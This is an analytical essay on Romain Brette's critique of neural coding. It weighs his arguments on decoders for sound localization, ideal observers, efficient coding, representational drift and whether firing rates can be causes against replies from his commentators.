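In *Some propositions for future spatial hearing research (III)*, Brette remarks that the most active neuron, the average activity and the whole pattern of activity all vary with sound location, so all of them are codes for it. An experimenter can guess the location from any of them. Finding a fourth measure that also works wouldn't help show which one the animal uses to turn toward a sound.

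What one can ask is which of these measures would still work outside the laboratory. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette, in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, simulated up to 480 neurons, with best delays drawn from measurements in guinea pigs and cats. They played the model a wide range of sounds, 11 hours for each simulated cell. Recording as much from real neurons one at a time would have taken more than seven months. They then compared several decoders:

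- The peak decoder takes the best delay of the most active neuron. In a smoothed version it first averages over neurons with similar best delays.
- The hemispheric decoder subtracts the total spike count of one hemisphere from that of the other, divides by the sum, and looks up which delay usually goes with the result.
- The pattern decoder compares the activity of all the neurons with a stored average pattern for each delay and picks the closest match.

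Slope coding did well when only the delay varied, as earlier studies had found. For the guinea pig model, the hemispheric decoder was nearly as good as the pattern decoder at low frequencies. It broke down when the sounds changed in other respects, because the difference between the hemispheres depends on how large the delay is relative to one cycle of the sound wave. A delay of 200 microseconds is a tenth of a cycle at 500 hertz, but a tenth of a cycle at 1,000 hertz is 100 microseconds. A decoder calibrated at 1,000 hertz will therefore estimate a 200-microsecond delay in a 500-hertz tone as 100 microseconds.

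The simulations showed this error. After training on white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, the hemispheric decoder placed sounds with more low-frequency power too close to straight ahead. Background noise pushed its estimates in the same direction. At high frequencies the difference between the hemispheres became ambiguous as well, and around 1,300 hertz a single value could correspond to either 100 or 300 microseconds. Goodman and colleagues tried to rescue the decoder by leaving out neurons tuned above 1,200 hertz and correcting the rest for their best frequency. This helped, but the decoder still did worse than real listeners:

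| Species | Average error of the corrected hemispheric decoder | Average error of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5° | 2–4° |
| Human | about 10° at best | about 5° |
| Barn owl | more than 30° | less than about 10° |

The comparison favors the decoder, which only had to locate broadband noise in the horizontal plane in quiet, while the listeners in most of these experiments also had to judge height. Nobody had measured how well guinea pigs locate sounds, so slope coding remains possible in them. In larger animals, evidence from brain damage counts against it. Cats and people who lose the inferior colliculus (a midbrain structure that receives these signals) on one side have trouble locating sounds on the opposite side but locate those on the same side almost normally. If the brain located sounds by comparing the two hemispheres, this damage should disrupt localization on both sides.

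The pattern decoder did best throughout because it uses the differences between neurons that summing discards. When Goodman and colleagues made the simulated neurons more alike, its advantage disappeared. They offered the decoder as a way to estimate how much information is available, not as a description of the auditory system. The responses were simulated, so the figures depend on how accurate the model is. Still, the study shows that the distinction between sensitivity and specificity has practical consequences. It also uses the vocabulary of codes and decoders freely, which shows that researchers can draw the distinction without giving up that vocabulary.

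Animals also locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in intensity between the ears. For decades the standard view was that neurons in the lateral superior olive, another part of the brainstem, encode this difference by subtracting the intensity at one ear from that at the other. The recorded neurons did have suitable tuning, but a 2018 study by Franken, Joris and Smith, which Brette cites in the reply, indicated that they were mostly interneurons, the local cells of the region. Experimenters had missed the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas, because these fire only briefly in response to a sound from the side. One case cannot establish how common this mistake is. Brette's explanation, that the coding story was too attractive for anyone to check, is plausible, though the principal neurons' brief firing would have made them easy to miss anyway.

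### What an ideal observer has to know

Neuroscientists often support a coding claim by showing that an ideal observer of the neurons could do as well as the animal. *Frequency-Invariant Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Mammals* (2011) noted that theories of the code for sound location could use the firing rates of the best single neurons to explain how finely listeners distinguish delays between the ears. But all the quantitative theories had assumed sounds with a fixed spectrum, even though a sound's frequency strongly alters how these neurons fire.

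The mathematics of the ideal observer makes plain what this assumption hides. Let r be the recorded response and d the delay. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each delay given the response is

p(d | r) ∝ p(r | d) p(d)

where ∝ means "is proportional to." The observer needs to know p(r | d), how likely each response is at each delay, and p(d), how often each delay occurs. The experimenter knows both, having measured the responses and chosen the delays. A listener outside the laboratory doesn't know in advance what the sound will be. If s stands for everything else about it, such as its spectrum, its loudness and the background noise, the observer has to consider every possibility:

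p(d | r) ∝ Σₛ p(r | d, s) p(d, s)

Now the observer must know how the neurons respond to every combination of delay and sound, and how often each combination occurs. For 480 neurons and delays from −300 to +300 microseconds in steps of 10, a table of average responses to one kind of sound has 480 × 61 = 29,280 entries. If the neurons respond differently to a hundred kinds of sound, the full table has almost three million. The objection is that the spike counts do not contain this table. Its size is not the problem, since brains have a very large number of synapses. When an experimenter says that a neuron's response carries a certain amount of information about the delay, that amount depends on both the response and the table.

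Goodman and colleagues measured how much this extra knowledge helps. All their decoders were far more accurate when trained and tested within a single narrow frequency band than when trained on broadband noise and tested on narrowband sounds. Training within the band gives a decoder information about the test sounds in advance. Goodman and colleagues also distinguish acuity, the ability to tell two locations apart, from accuracy, the ability to get one location right. A neuron with a steep tuning curve can explain acuity, but an owl needs accuracy to catch a mouse.

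The table may also become inaccurate over time because many sensory neurons adapt. The same firing rate can mean a strong stimulus that has lasted a while or a weaker one that has just begun. In *Why does a constant stimulus feel constant?*, Brette points out that a steady tone seems steady to us while the firing rate of every auditory nerve fiber declines. Some researchers interpret adaptation as a way to transmit more information about the stimulus. Brette objects that this holds only if the receiver has information about how the code has changed. To support their claim, these researchers should show that downstream neurons compensate for the adaptation, which an increase in mutual information does not show.

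This is the strongest part of Brette's case. It shows that a match between an ideal observer and an animal is weak evidence either that the brain uses the neurons in question or that it has something equivalent to the table, though both remain possible. The argument does not affect Perkel and Bullock's use of such a decoder to rule out candidate codes.

### Can the brain encode the context too?

One response is that other neurons can supply the information missing from one neuron's firing. If firing in V1 depends on contrast as well as angle, perhaps a second group of neurons encodes contrast and the brain uses their activity to correct for its effect on the first group. The two cones seem to work similarly, since the ratio of their responses doesn't depend on light intensity.

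Brette answers that the context defines the variables as well as adding unwanted variation. The ratio of the cones' responses indicates wavelength only if the light has a single wavelength. When light of 550 nanometers at intensity 1 is mixed with light of 600 nanometers at intensity 2, cone 1 responds with 2.0 and cone 2 with 0.7. The ratio of about 2.9 would normally indicate a wavelength between the two, but the mixture contains no light of that wavelength. A third cone would make only some of these mixtures distinguishable.

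The delay between the ears has the same weakness. A program can estimate it by shifting one ear's signal until it best matches the other's, but Brette observes that the program will return a number whether there is one sound source, several or none. Similarly, a neuron tuned to the angle of a bar still fires at some rate when there is no bar, and one tuned to the location of a sound still fires when there are two sounds or only wind. Adding neurons that encode the number of sources would not solve the problem, because what counts as a source also depends on the situation, and any further variable would have conditions of its own.

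The argument is a sound warning about experiments whose only possible stimuli are bars or single clicks, but it proves less about representation than Brette needs. Human color vision does confuse mixtures with single wavelengths. People see red and green light from a screen as yellow, although the screen emits no yellow light. Nobody concludes from this that the brain doesn't use the cones to see color. A signal can be useful to an animal, and can even represent something for it, while being wrong in unusual conditions. The example does show that the content of a representation need not be the parameter the experimenter varies. The cones support the perception of something like surface color in ordinary scenes, and an experimenter who varies only wavelength will not discover that.

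### Information by reference

Brette argues that even if some pattern of activity corresponded to the location of a sound under all conditions, it wouldn't inform the animal about location, because a code provides information only by reference to something the reader already understands. The thermometer without a scale was an example of a missing codebook. Brette adds that a codebook alone would not be enough. The Rosetta Stone, which paired hieroglyphs with ancient Greek, helped only people who already knew Greek.

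In his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette calls this the epistemic problem and states it more formally. Let X be a property of the world and Y the neural activity it produces. An organism that observed only Y could never tell whether X or something else, X′, had produced it. The organism might learn that Y correlates with Z, another signal that already represents X. Y would then represent X indirectly, but we would still need to explain how Z came to represent X, and saying that Z is a code for X cannot explain it.

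Postulating a decoder in the brain only moves the problem to the decoder's output. A decoder for sound location would have to turn the activity of the brainstem neurons into a location, but neurons produce only more firing. An observer would then have to interpret that firing, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the little man in the head who would have to watch the final result.

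Brette proposes instead that perceptual information consists of relations available to the organism itself, either between sensory signals or between an action and its consequences. For example, while a sound lasts, the signal at one ear may match the signal at the other after a constant delay. If that delay changes when the animal turns its head, the delay relates to the source's position relative to the head rather than to what the source is. The animal could in principle pick up these facts without being told the true location. Brette does not claim to have a full theory of how neurons would do this, and the reply concedes that the alternative raises more questions than it answers.

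### The paradox of efficient coding

A receiver without a codebook could try to work out the code from regularities in the messages, as people do when they break simple ciphers using the frequency of the letter E in English. But if Barlow's efficient coding hypothesis is right, early sensory stages remove the redundancy that this method relies on. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* calls this the paradox of the efficient code: the more efficient a code is, the less a receiver can understand of it.

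Consider a source that sends four letters with unequal probabilities.

| Letter | Probability | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

If the letters are independent, their entropy is 1.75 bits, and the codewords also average 1.75 digits per letter, so no code could be shorter. In the resulting string, 0 and 1 are equally likely at every point, whatever came before, as in a series of coin tosses. A perfectly efficient code for the weather or for chess moves would produce a string with the same statistics, so someone who had only the digits could not tell which subject they were about.

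Each sensory neuron would have its own such code, adapted to its own inputs, and Brette likens the result to the Tower of Babel. One reader of the post objected that a neuron that is active only during pain seems perfectly efficient but not random. Such a neuron is not efficient in the required sense, because pain tends to last, so the neuron's state at one moment mostly predicts its state at the next. An efficient code would have removed that redundancy, but the redundant signal would be easier to use. Real neurons are between full redundancy and perfect efficiency, so the paradox applies in full only to a perfectly efficient code, which no nervous system is likely to reach.

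### Receivers shaped by evolution or learning

A receiver with the right wiring can use even a perfectly efficient code. Anyone with the table of four letters can decode the string of digits without error, and a machine can do so without understanding the letters. The movement circuit in the two-neuron example is simpler still, since it applies a threshold of 15 spikes and this requires no knowledge of what the spikes mean.

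Evolution can explain how the threshold came to be set at a useful value without assuming that the animal has access to both the stimulus and its neural activity. Animals whose circuits turned them toward predators left fewer offspring, so selection depended on where the predators really were. The correspondence between stimulus and activity therefore affects which wiring survives, even though no animal ever inspects it.

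Learning can do something similar within one lifetime. An animal that turns toward a sound usually sees what made it, so vision can correct hearing. Goodman and colleagues make this point themselves, citing a comparison of 23 mammalian species in which the width of a species' field of best vision best predicted how finely it locates sounds. This is a correlation between species, but one would expect it if hearing only has to be precise enough to direct the eyes. They add that neurons could acquire the pattern decoder's stored patterns through Hebbian plasticity, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together.

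Brette has sketched how a neuron might learn the location of a sound without a teacher. A source usually stays in place for a while as its sound fluctuates. If a neuron adjusts its connections so that its activity changes as slowly as possible without becoming constant, that activity should come to depend on the source's location and not on the fluctuations. It is an open question whether neurons in the inferior colliculus follow such a rule, but the proposal shows that a receiver can use structure over time that a single spike count lacks.

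Some evidence also suggests that human hearing incorporates knowledge of natural sounds. *Natural ITD statistics predict human auditory spatial perception* examined how quickly the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears changes with direction, and how variable that delay is in natural conditions. Together, these predicted how well people discriminate delays and how readily they detect a sound from a new place. This suggests that listeners have some of the knowledge an ideal observer would need for the task, though it doesn't show where in the brain that knowledge is stored or whether it is inherited or acquired.

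The argument from reference therefore succeeds against the view that correspondence alone gives neural activity its meaning. It does not refute an account in which the meaning depends on a receiver whose wiring evolution or learning has fitted to the world. Such a receiver also ends the regress of decoders, because the last step is a movement that succeeds or fails and needs no interpreter. Brette can accept most of this, since an account that depends on the results of actions is close to the alternative he recommends. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to keep calling the activity a code. It is also practical, because a scientist who appeals to such a receiver has to provide evidence that it exists, and a tuning curve does not provide that evidence.

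### Odor responses that drift

A receiver with fixed wiring works only while the activity it receives keeps the same relation to the world. Research on smell has since tested that condition. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* (2017) examined the piriform cortex of mice, the largest cortical area devoted to smell. A linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, correctly identified the odor, out of 13, on 94 percent of trials when the researchers pooled six recording sites, and on an average of 71 percent with a single site. By the usual standard, these neurons encode odor identity.

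Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded electrically from single neurons in the same area and followed them for weeks. At any given time, the responses were distinct enough to tell the odors apart. But they changed gradually, and a linear classifier trained on the first day's recordings performed close to chance after 32 days. Teaching the mice to fear an odor did not stabilize the responses to it. Exposing the mice to the same odor every day slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the exposure stopped.

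Drift varies in strength across the brain. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* followed 126 neurons in the bulb, which supplies the piriform cortex with its input. When a classifier trained at one time was tested four weeks later, its accuracy fell from 52 to 33 percent in awake mice and from 56 to 37 percent under anesthesia, still well above chance. Switching between wakefulness and anesthesia on a single day reduced accuracy more than the four weeks did. In people, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* (2025) used brain scans of the insula, a region involved in taste. Classifiers identified tastes less well across days than within a day, but the effect was small and barely significant. Odors showed no significant drop, either because the responses were stable or possibly because the scans were too coarse to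 detect a change.

The results from the piriform cortex seriously challenge the idea of a receiver that applies the same fixed weights to the same neurons month after month. They fit Brette's demand that anyone who speaks of decoding explain how the decoder stays matched to a changing code, but they do not show that the mouse lacks a receiver. The receiver's connections may adjust as the responses drift, some property of the population that the classifier did not use may remain stable, or the mouse may recognize familiar odors by another route. An experimenter can restore the classifier's accuracy by retraining it each day, but must supply the names of the odors again. A mouse would need another source of correction, such as food, danger or the steadier signals from the olfactory bulb, and we cannot tell from recordings of the drift whether it uses one.

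## Brette's second argument: correlates need not be causes (2019)

Brette's second argument is that even if a pattern of activity stood for something to the animal, a scientist would still have to show that the pattern does anything. Nobody in the dispute doubts that spikes have effects. In a commentary, Huetz and colleagues pointed out that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds. Brette replied that the causal power of neural activity was not the issue. A coding variable is only one measure of that activity. Stimulation that adds spikes changes their count, timing and pattern across fibers together, so researchers can't tell from it which of them matters.

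The modest version of the argument is that researchers who have shown that a coding variable varies with a stimulus still need separate evidence that it has a causal role. The strong version is that coding variables cannot have a causal role, because they are averages and other statistics, and only particular events such as individual spikes can cause anything. Barack and Jaegle (2019) attribute the strong version to Brette in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, a commentary on his article. Brette's reply leans toward that version, describing the firing rate as an abstract construction that neurons do not manipulate as such, since they react to individual spikes.

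### Blood oxygen, heartbeats and a swimming cell

Researchers can work out what a person is looking at from the blood-oxygen signal of an fMRI scan. In *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), Brette notes that oxygen levels in the visual cortex vary with the orientation of a bar much as firing rates do. By the usual standard, blood oxygen therefore encodes orientation, but nobody concludes that the brain computes with it. The signal peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire, when the person may already have said what they saw.

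Like neuron B, the signal can be decoded without causing what the decoder predicts. A crude lesion experiment would not expose the mistake of treating it as a cause, because the visual cortex stops working within seconds without a blood supply. Vision therefore depends on oxygen, but not on the small differences in oxygen from which the experimenter decodes the bar's tilt.

The change in blood flow is known to be an after-effect of spiking, and Brette argues that the firing rate could be one too. In a theory developed by Sophie Denève and colleagues, a neuron fires only when a spike at that moment would reduce an error in the network's running estimate of a signal. The timing of the spikes makes the correction. The number of spikes also varies with the stimulus, because some stimuli require more corrections, but in this theory it reflects only how much work the neuron is doing, and so how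 much energy it uses. Such a neuron would have a tuning curve, and so would one whose firing rate drove the next stage. As long as the theory could be true, a tuning curve cannot establish that the rate is the cause.

The heart is an example in which the less informative variable is the one that matters. Its cells spike at a higher rate when an animal runs faster, so one could say that they encode running speed. Once an experimenter knows the rate, knowing exactly when each cell fires adds no information about speed, so a coding analysis would dismiss timing as uninformative. But the heart pumps only because its cells fire in a fixed order. The upper chambers contract a fraction of a second before the lower ones, which gives the lower ones time to fill. If the cells kept the same average rate but fired at uncoordinated times, the heart would quiver and pump almost no blood.

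Schultz and Gava objected in their commentary that this is not a "reasonable coding analysis," because it picks the wrong coding variables. Brette answered that the dispute is about how to pick the right ones. Schultz and Gava define neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neuronal activity. They could exclude the heart because its cells aren't neurons, but that would not help anyone choose between rate and timing in the brain.

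The heart case shows only that ranking variables by how much information they carry about a stimulus can get their order of causal importance wrong. Other things being equal, a heart that beats faster delivers more blood to the muscles, so a defender of rates could cite the case as an example of a rate with a causal role.

Brette's third case is *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims in fresh water by beating thousands of tiny hairs called cilia. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* (Brette, 2021) describes how many kinds of stimulus trigger a spike, carried by calcium, that makes the cell swim backward, turn and set off again. In *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the "swimming neuron"* (2023), Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues modeled the spike and the movement it produces, using electrical recordings from immobilized cells and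 simultaneous measurements of how their cilia beat.

A stimulus produces a graded change in the cell's voltage, which the spike then turns into an all-or-none event. Brette points out that this conversion discards information about the stimulus. Engineers accept such losses to send a signal over a long distance, but here everything happens inside one cell, so the spike makes more sense as a decision to reverse the cilia.

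The cell's spikes also vary with the concentration of chemicals in the water, so one could ask how well the spikes encode that concentration. Suppose each spike sends the cell in a random new direction, and the cell is equally likely to be heading toward food or away from it. The invented rules below give the chance of a spike in each second. The information is how much one can learn about the cell's heading from one second of spiking.

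| Rule | Chance of a spike, heading toward food | Chance of a spike, heading away | Information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | finds food |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | swims away from food |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 bit | drifts toward food |

Under the noisy rule, the cell keeps going for ten seconds on average when heading toward food and two seconds when heading away. It does far better than a cell with the reversed rule, even though the reversed rule carries nearly seven times as much information. Mutual information is the same whichever heading triggers the spikes, but the choice of heading determines whether the cell tends to move toward food or away from it.

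Evolution should therefore favor whichever rule feeds the cell, even if another rule is more informative. Brette argues more generally that organisms may well be efficient at surviving and reproducing, but it does not follow that they are efficient at coding. The cell still needs some information, since it could not find food this way if it spiked equally often in both directions. Brette has continued to study *Paramecium* while working on a book, *The Brain, in Theory*, which is the subject of the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 235 Romain Brette*.

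### Averages that no neuron receives

These three cases show that a correlate may fail to be a cause, or may not be the cause that matters most. Brette also has an argument meant to apply to coding variables in general. What a physical system does next depends on its present state. Brette argues that because neural activity is measured over a window of time, the measurement cannot be the state on which the brain's later activity depends. A firing rate, for example, is an average that someone has to compute from spikes that occurred at different moments, in different neurons or on different trials.

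A famous example is the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005. The neuron, recorded in a patient with epilepsy, responded to pictures of the actress but hardly at all to pictures of other people. They measured its response as the median number of spikes across presentations, counted from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

Suppose six presentations of a picture produce 3, 4, 5, 5, 9 and 12 spikes. The median is 5, but on the last presentation the cells downstream receive 12 spikes, and on the first the median doesn't exist yet. The patient may also have recognized the face by half a second after the picture appears, when 500 of the window's 700 milliseconds are still to come. Brette adds that people do not experience percepts "on average."

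The median in the published report therefore cannot cause the patient to recognize Jennifer Aniston. But this result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody needs to think the median is a cause. It summarizes the bursts of spikes that occurred on every presentation, and those bursts may well have had effects. To discredit the coding variable, Brette has to show that the summary leaves out something the receiving cells respond to.

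Brette describes a test for this. Suppose neurons P and Q each fire one spike per trial. Their spikes always coincide, but they occur at 20 milliseconds on one trial and 70 on the next. A third neuron, T, fires only when spikes from P and Q arrive together, so it fires on every trial. An experimenter then delivers P's spike from the first trial along with Q's spike from the second. P and Q have the same firing rates as before, but T stays silent because their spikes no longer arrive together. If T responded only to rates, shuffling the trials would have made no difference.

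The test can be put as an equation. Let x be the incoming spike trains, S(x) the train that the receiving neuron produces, and R the operation that turns spike trains into rates. Rates alone can account for what the neuron does only if there is some function f for which

R(S(x)) = f(R(x))

for every x that occurs. On the right, one finds the input rates and computes the output rate from them. On the left, one lets the spikes have their effects and measures the output rate afterward. For neuron T no such f exists, because two inputs with the same rates lead to different outputs. If T instead fired once for every ten spikes it received, whenever they came, then f would simply divide the total input rate by ten. Whether a rate can be a cause thus depends on the receiver.

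Cortical neurons often receive around 10,000 inputs. In the 1990s Softky and Koch pointed out that if thousands of independent inputs averaged out, their total would be nearly constant and the neuron would fire at regular intervals, but cortical neurons fire irregularly. Shadlen and Newsome answered that irregular firing is possible if the average input stays below the neuron's threshold, so that only chance fluctuations trigger spikes.

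Brette replies that a neuron in this condition is extremely sensitive to correlations between its inputs. If each of N inputs has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two is c, the variance of their sum is approximately

N + cN²

With 10,000 inputs, a correlation of only 0.0001 between each pair doubles the variance of their sum. Ordinary recordings are far too short to detect a correlation that small. Neurons create such correlations themselves, because each output spike depends on the input spikes that preceded it. Two sets of inputs could therefore have the same firing rates but drive the neuron differently.

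Theorists can derive a network's behavior from rates alone if they assume that its connections are sparse and random and that each neuron generates plenty of noise itself. According to Brette, real cortical circuits meet neither condition. Neighboring cells often form clusters, and isolated neurons respond to the same fluctuating current with spikes that are reproducible to the millisecond. Theorists therefore can't take the reduction from spikes to rates for granted. These findings don't establish how large the error is in any particular circuit, though, and it may be negligible for some purposes.

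A cortical neuron never responds to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice. This variation can come from precise coordination, although defenders of rates often take it to show that individual spikes must be unimportant. Suppose two neurons have identical effects on a target, and a circuit lets exactly one of them fire on each trial. Over 100 trials, each fires about 50 times, in no obvious order. An experimenter who recorded them separately would describe each as firing at random with a probability of one half. Two independent neurons with that probability would both fire on about 25 trials and both stay silent on another 25, but the target of this pair receives exactly one spike on every trial. The rates are accurate but omit this regularity, which is what matters for the target.

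### The summed activity of two hemispheres

Slope coding treats an average over neurons, the total activity of each hemisphere, as a cause. Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks (2005), in *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex*, proposed a version for the cortex of cats. Most neurons they recorded responded best to sounds far to the left or right, but their responses changed most steeply near the middle, where listeners are most accurate. Taking the difference in activity between two opposed populations would make use of those steep changes.

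Unlike a median across trials, the total activity of the left inferior colliculus exists in each trial. For it to have a causal role, something downstream would have to respond to the total, no matter which neurons contributed. To test this, a researcher could add a fixed number of spikes to one colliculus, choosing differently tuned neurons each time. If the brain uses the total, the sound should seem to move by the same amount every time.

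The effects of losing one colliculus already count against the total. Goodman and colleagues simulated this damage in their guinea pig model by deleting every neuron whose best delay favored one side and then retraining the decoders. The pattern decoder became much worse for sounds on the affected side and hardly changed for the others, which matches the findings in cats and patients.

Lesions are imprecise, however, because they remove a whole structure instead of setting its total activity to a chosen value. They may also be incomplete, and the animal has time to adapt before testing. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that cats and people use the summed activity to locate sounds. This conclusion applies to this particular sum and does not follow from the fact that the sum is an aggregate.

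### Codes and loops

Brette's third line of attack concerns the order in which causes act. One can reconstruct it as follows.

1. In a code, influence runs one way: the stimulus determines the encoder's activity, which determines the decoder's, which determines the output.
2. Anyone who explains behavior by a neural code attributes this one-way order to its causes.
3. In an animal, neurons act back on the neurons that drive them, and movements change what the senses receive next.
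4. In a system of this kind, the parts determine one another, and none of them comes first.
5. Neural codes therefore misdescribe the causes of behavior.

Brette compared the brain to a tent, in which "different elements are co-determined." The poles keep the fabric taut, and the taut fabric keeps the poles upright. In his reply, Brette added two complaints to the one about sequence: coding explanations leave out when things happen, and they allow no room for autonomy because they treat activity as the result of an outside event.

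Good evidence supports the third premise. Many cortical neurons are active without any stimulus, and in studies that Brette cites, much of a neuron's variation from trial to trial follows the activity of its neighbors. Tuning curves in V1 also change with the task the animal is doing.

In the stretch reflex, stretching a muscle makes a sensory neuron fire and excite a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract and so reduces the stretch. Because of this loop, the sensory neuron's tuning curve relates its firing to a stretch that the firing itself changes. Brette argues that to understand the reflex, it is enough to show that the circuit and the muscle together settle into a stable state, without looking for a code for stretch in the sensory neuron or a subtraction in the motor neuron.

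Suppose a load would stretch the muscle by 12 millimeters if there were no reflex, and that each millimeter of stretch produces enough contraction to take back 3 millimeters. If the contraction builds up gradually, the muscle settles at the stretch x for which

x = 12 − 3x

which is 3 millimeters. An experimenter who instead holds the muscle at 12 millimeters will record a response that this load would never sustain in the intact animal. Timing matters too. If the whole correction arrives after a long delay, a stretch of 12 millimeters calls forth a contraction of 36, and the muscle overshoots instead of settling. The tuning curve of the sensory neuron is the same in both cases, so it cannot reveal whether the reflex will steady the limb or shake it.

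The fourth premise is less secure. Events in a loop still occur in order, even though the loop has no first part. The stretch at one moment affects the sensory neuron a few milliseconds later, and the neuron's spikes then affect the muscle. If a surgeon cuts the sensory nerve, the same load stretches the muscle by the full 12 millimeters, so the nerve's activity clearly had a causal role. Barack and Jaegle similarly object that a circular system can contain one-way relations between pairs of elements. The second premise is also doubtful, because a researcher can say that a neuron encodes stretch without denying that its firing affects the stretch in turn. The argument still supports a warning about experiments that break the loop, for example by fixing an animal's head or holding a muscle still. Such experiments may measure a relation correctly and still mislead researchers about what happens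 when the animal can move. Brette's reply also illustrates this danger with a parking lot and a set of gears.

### Can an aggregate be a cause?

The strong conclusion depends on the idea that averages have no effects. Gas pressure is a counterexample. It results from the impacts of many molecules, none of which has a pressure, yet raising the pressure in a cylinder pushes the piston out. This happens whether an engineer heats the gas or pumps in more, and regardless of which molecules strike the piston. If changing an aggregate reliably changes the outcome, and changing the details without changing the aggregate does not, there seems to be no good reason to deny that the aggregate is a cause.

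The example of gases also undermines the argument from time windows. Brette points out that one cannot define pressure from the state of the particles at a single instant, because it depends on the force they exert as they hit a surface over at least a short time. But pressure still moves the piston, so a quantity can be a cause even if defining it requires a time window.

A neuron can also carry its recent past in its present state. Suppose each incoming spike raises a cell's voltage by one unit, and the effect fades by a factor of e every 20 milliseconds. Spikes that arrived 10 and 30 milliseconds ago now contribute 0.61 and 0.22 units, so the voltage is a weighted count of recent spikes, without anyone having to collect them. In a slow muscle, where the effect of each spike lasts much longer, the count matters more and the exact timing less.

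Different averages therefore deserve different verdicts:

| Average | Can it be a cause? |
|---|---|
| Over trials | No, although it may be a good estimate of something that occurs on every trial |
| Over neurons | Yes, if a receiver pools their spikes and it does not matter which neurons fired |
| Over a period that has just ended | Yes, if the receiver's present state retains enough of it |
| Over a period that continues after the response | No, because part of it comes too late |

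Experiments have found firing rates that pass the test. In Wilson's locusts and O'Connor's mice, experimenters varied spike timing while keeping the rate the same, and the behavior followed the rate. In the crustacean muscles that are sensitive to the pattern of spikes, the rate fails the test.

Brette had anticipated the comparison with gases in 2015 and gave reasons to doubt that it extends to the brain. Physicists established the laws of pressure and temperature by experiment before anyone derived them from the motion of particles, whereas no one has established comparable laws for firing rates. Gas molecules are also interchangeable, but each neuron has its own connections, shaped by learning. These are serious reasons to expect that many proposed averages are not causes. But they are empirical reasons, and they would be irrelevant if averages could never be causes.

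The 2015 article is more careful than the strong conclusion. It allows that interactions between spikes might reduce to interactions between rates under certain conditions, but puts the burden of proof on those who rely on the reduction. They can meet it for a particular circuit by holding the rate constant while scrambling the spikes, then changing the rate.

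## The defense of coding language and Brette's answers (2019)

The commentators who defended coding language made several different claims. Some used "code" to mean only a description of how neurons respond to events. Others used it to mean part of a theory in which the brain computes with symbols, a claim that needs much more evidence. Brette replied that even defenders who started from a modest definition went on to use the word in a stronger sense.

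### Codes as rules

Schultz and Gava (2019), in *Neural codes*, used the least demanding definition of a neural code. They called it "the set of rules which neurons obey," and more specifically the rules that relate events in the world to neuronal activity. On this definition, a researcher can discover a code much as a physicist discovers how the length of a metal rod depends on its temperature, without supposing that anything reads it. Schultz and Gava hold that understanding the brain ultimately requires information theory, but they present knowledge of codes as a necessary step, not as the whole explanation. Other engineering tools, such as control theory, would then help explain what circuits do while an animal behaves.

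Brette has no quarrel with a definition this broad, but objects to the idea that the world is "mapped" onto neural activity. It pictures the animal as a device with stimuli going in and behavior coming out, so that any activity the stimulus does not determine has to count as noise. For Brette, much of that activity is the brain's own, and the environment influences it without dictating it. This is a fair complaint about experiments that average over many presentations of a stimulus, though the definition does not require averaging. A rule can include the neuron's own past, for example

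r(t) = f(s(t), r(t − 1))

where the response r at time t depends on the current stimulus s and on the response a moment earlier.

The two sides also talked past each other about information. Brette had suggested that an organism builds information about its world, roughly as scientists build knowledge. Schultz and Gava objected that "information cannot be built." They presumably had in mind a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z is calculated from Y alone, then Z cannot carry more information than Y does about any third variable X:

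I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The theorem allows processing to make the remaining information easier to use, as the two cones with the invented responses show. The pair of responses differs for each of the four lights, so it provides 2 bits about which light is on. Dividing one response by the other leaves only 1 bit, because the ratio doesn't reveal the intensity. But a receiver that needs the wavelength can get it by applying a single threshold to the ratio, which wouldn't work with either cone's response alone. The theorem therefore does not count against Brette, who was proposing a different definition of information, though a different word would have avoided the confusion.

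Schultz and Gava's definition survives Brette's criticism. But it covers only correspondence, so anyone who adopts it still needs separate evidence that the animal uses the neural activity.

### Parts with functions

Brette had claimed in his article that function belongs to the whole organism and not to its components, so it makes no sense to call one group of neurons an encoder and another a decoder. Barack and Jaegle replied that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys remove toxins from it, even if the goals these functions serve are the organism's. Some kinds of function do not involve goals. A part's causal-role function, for example, is what it contributes to something the larger system can do. Where goals matter, a scientist can account for them by asking how neurons encode things that affect the animal's survival, such as the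 distance to a predator.

Barack and Jaegle also defended coding as a case of explanation by decomposition. A psychologist might break the ability to recognize a face down into simpler abilities, then break those down again, until the remaining ones require no intelligence. This is a standard answer to the homunculus problem, since none of the simplest parts has to understand anything. Barack and Jaegle argued that encoding and decoding suit this kind of explanation because they can be defined entirely by probabilities, but they added that "message contents still need to be determined." That is a large concession, because Brette's first argument was about contents. They disagreed with that argument too, but limited their commentary to causality.

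They are right that parts can have functions. In the two-neuron example, neuron A has the function of steering the animal, but neuron B does not, however well an experimenter can decode from it. Assigning a function to a group of neurons therefore requires the kind of evidence that Brette found missing from coding studies. Barack later co-wrote a paper (Pohl et al., 2026) that explicitly distinguishes a neural response's sensitivity to a feature from its being functional, meaning that the brain uses the response downstream.

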